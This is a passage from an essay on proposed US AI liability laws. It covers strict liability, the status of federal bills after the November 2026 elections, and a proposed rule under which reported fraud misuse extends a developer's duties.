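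The bill judges a product's design at the time of "sale or distribution". That time is easy to identify for a ladder, but less clear for a closed chatbot, which people use through a service that the developer runs every day. If a court decided that distribution happened only once, at release, the reports in June would come too late to show a defect. If it decided that each use was a new distribution, the ignored reports would be strong evidence for the later victims. Congress could settle this by stating that the developer of a closed model has a continuing duty.

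The worry that developers will refuse lawful requests is greatest under strict liability, because a developer cannot avoid liability by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. *S. 2937* would also apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. A developer might be strictly liable for a model it designed under different rules and can no longer change. This would be particularly hard on companies that have released open-weight models.

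Two newer bills cover only one kind of misuse. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. The firms could use such a law only if the ring had used an agent to hack someone, for example by breaking into the suppliers' email accounts. Limiting a law to one kind of misuse makes a developer's liability easier to predict, but it excludes victims who lose the same amount to the same ring in a different way.

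### Prospects after the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Stage reached | Claim for firms that paid after the reports |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Recommendations to Congress | Unclear; general state laws remain |
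| Ball's safe harbour | Academic proposal | Only for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct |
| Blackburn's draft | Released in March; not formally introduced when Stone wrote that month | Yes, under Title VII, if they prove a defect |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft; its frontier rules developed into the FRONTIER Act | No new claim |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, with 11 co-sponsors | None for harm on this scale |
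| Senate negotiators' draft | No published text; talks stalled in September | None in the terms Reuters reported |
| *S. 2937* | In committee | Yes, if they prove a defect |

Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election. The Democrats then won both houses, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need and are well short of the two-thirds of each house required to override a veto.

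A veto is a real possibility, since Reuters reported that President Trump considered existing powers over technology companies adequate. He prefers what his administration calls self-policing. The heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with him in September that includes internal and outside safety audits, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Under such an accord, a developer that ignored two reports of fraud would risk embarrassment but owe the firms nothing.

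Republicans and Democrats seem most likely to agree on the largest risks. In WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, says he hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress. If that is all they agree on, the federal duty to anticipate will cover weapons and large cyberattacks, and how fraud is treated will depend on the states. Lau and colleagues expect states may act faster than Congress.

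### A list that reports can lengthen

A combined rule could require developers to anticipate a list of severe misuses and to respond to all others when they are reported. The parts of such a rule already exist separately. The European Code of Practice names severe risks that developers must assess, and the EU's ban on non-consensual intimate images requires both precautions and a response to reports. Volokh's filter for false accusations and the Digital Services Act offer examples of how to handle complaints.

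These models lack a reliable way for reports about one developer to change what the others must look for. Crowell & Moring describe two proposals that would help. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would make developers promptly report serious incidents, including failures of critical safeguards, and a bill from Representative Deborah Ross would support voluntary reporting and tracking of flaws in AI systems. A legislature could build on these by letting a regulator add a class of misuse to the list once reports showed it was common or severe enough. Every developer whose model had the relevant ability would then have a fixed period, perhaps six months, to test for that misuse and add safeguards.

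Under this rule, the developer's time limit for closing the account would start with the bank's report on 3 June. If the limit were three days, firms that paid after 6 June could claim, provided the statute covered financial loss. The ten earlier firms could not, because this kind of fraud was not yet on the list. The regulator would also receive both reports. If it saw similar reports about other companies' models, it could add fraud involving changed bank details to the list. After that, a developer that released a chatbot without testing for this fraud would be in breach before the first firm paid.

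Each part has a weakness:

- **The list:** developers may treat it as complete and stop looking for anything else. A duty to search for other severe risks, like the one in the European Code, would reduce this problem but make the developer's obligations less certain.
- **The duty to respond:** it does almost nothing about open-weight models, so legislators would have to put more classes on the list for those models or accept that some victims will have no protection.
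- **The additions:** every report would bring a new duty closer, so developers would have a reason to classify reports as trivial or as duplicates. People reporting misuse should therefore be able to send a copy straight to the regulator.

The strongest objection to the scheme is that the list would grow too slowly. Many victims of fraud never learn that a criminal used AI, so a rule that counted only complaints would miss them. The regulator would need figures from banks and the police, and different thresholds for different harms. It might wait for several hundred reports of a new type of fraud before adding it to the list, but one credible report that a model had helped someone make a new kind of weapon should be enough.
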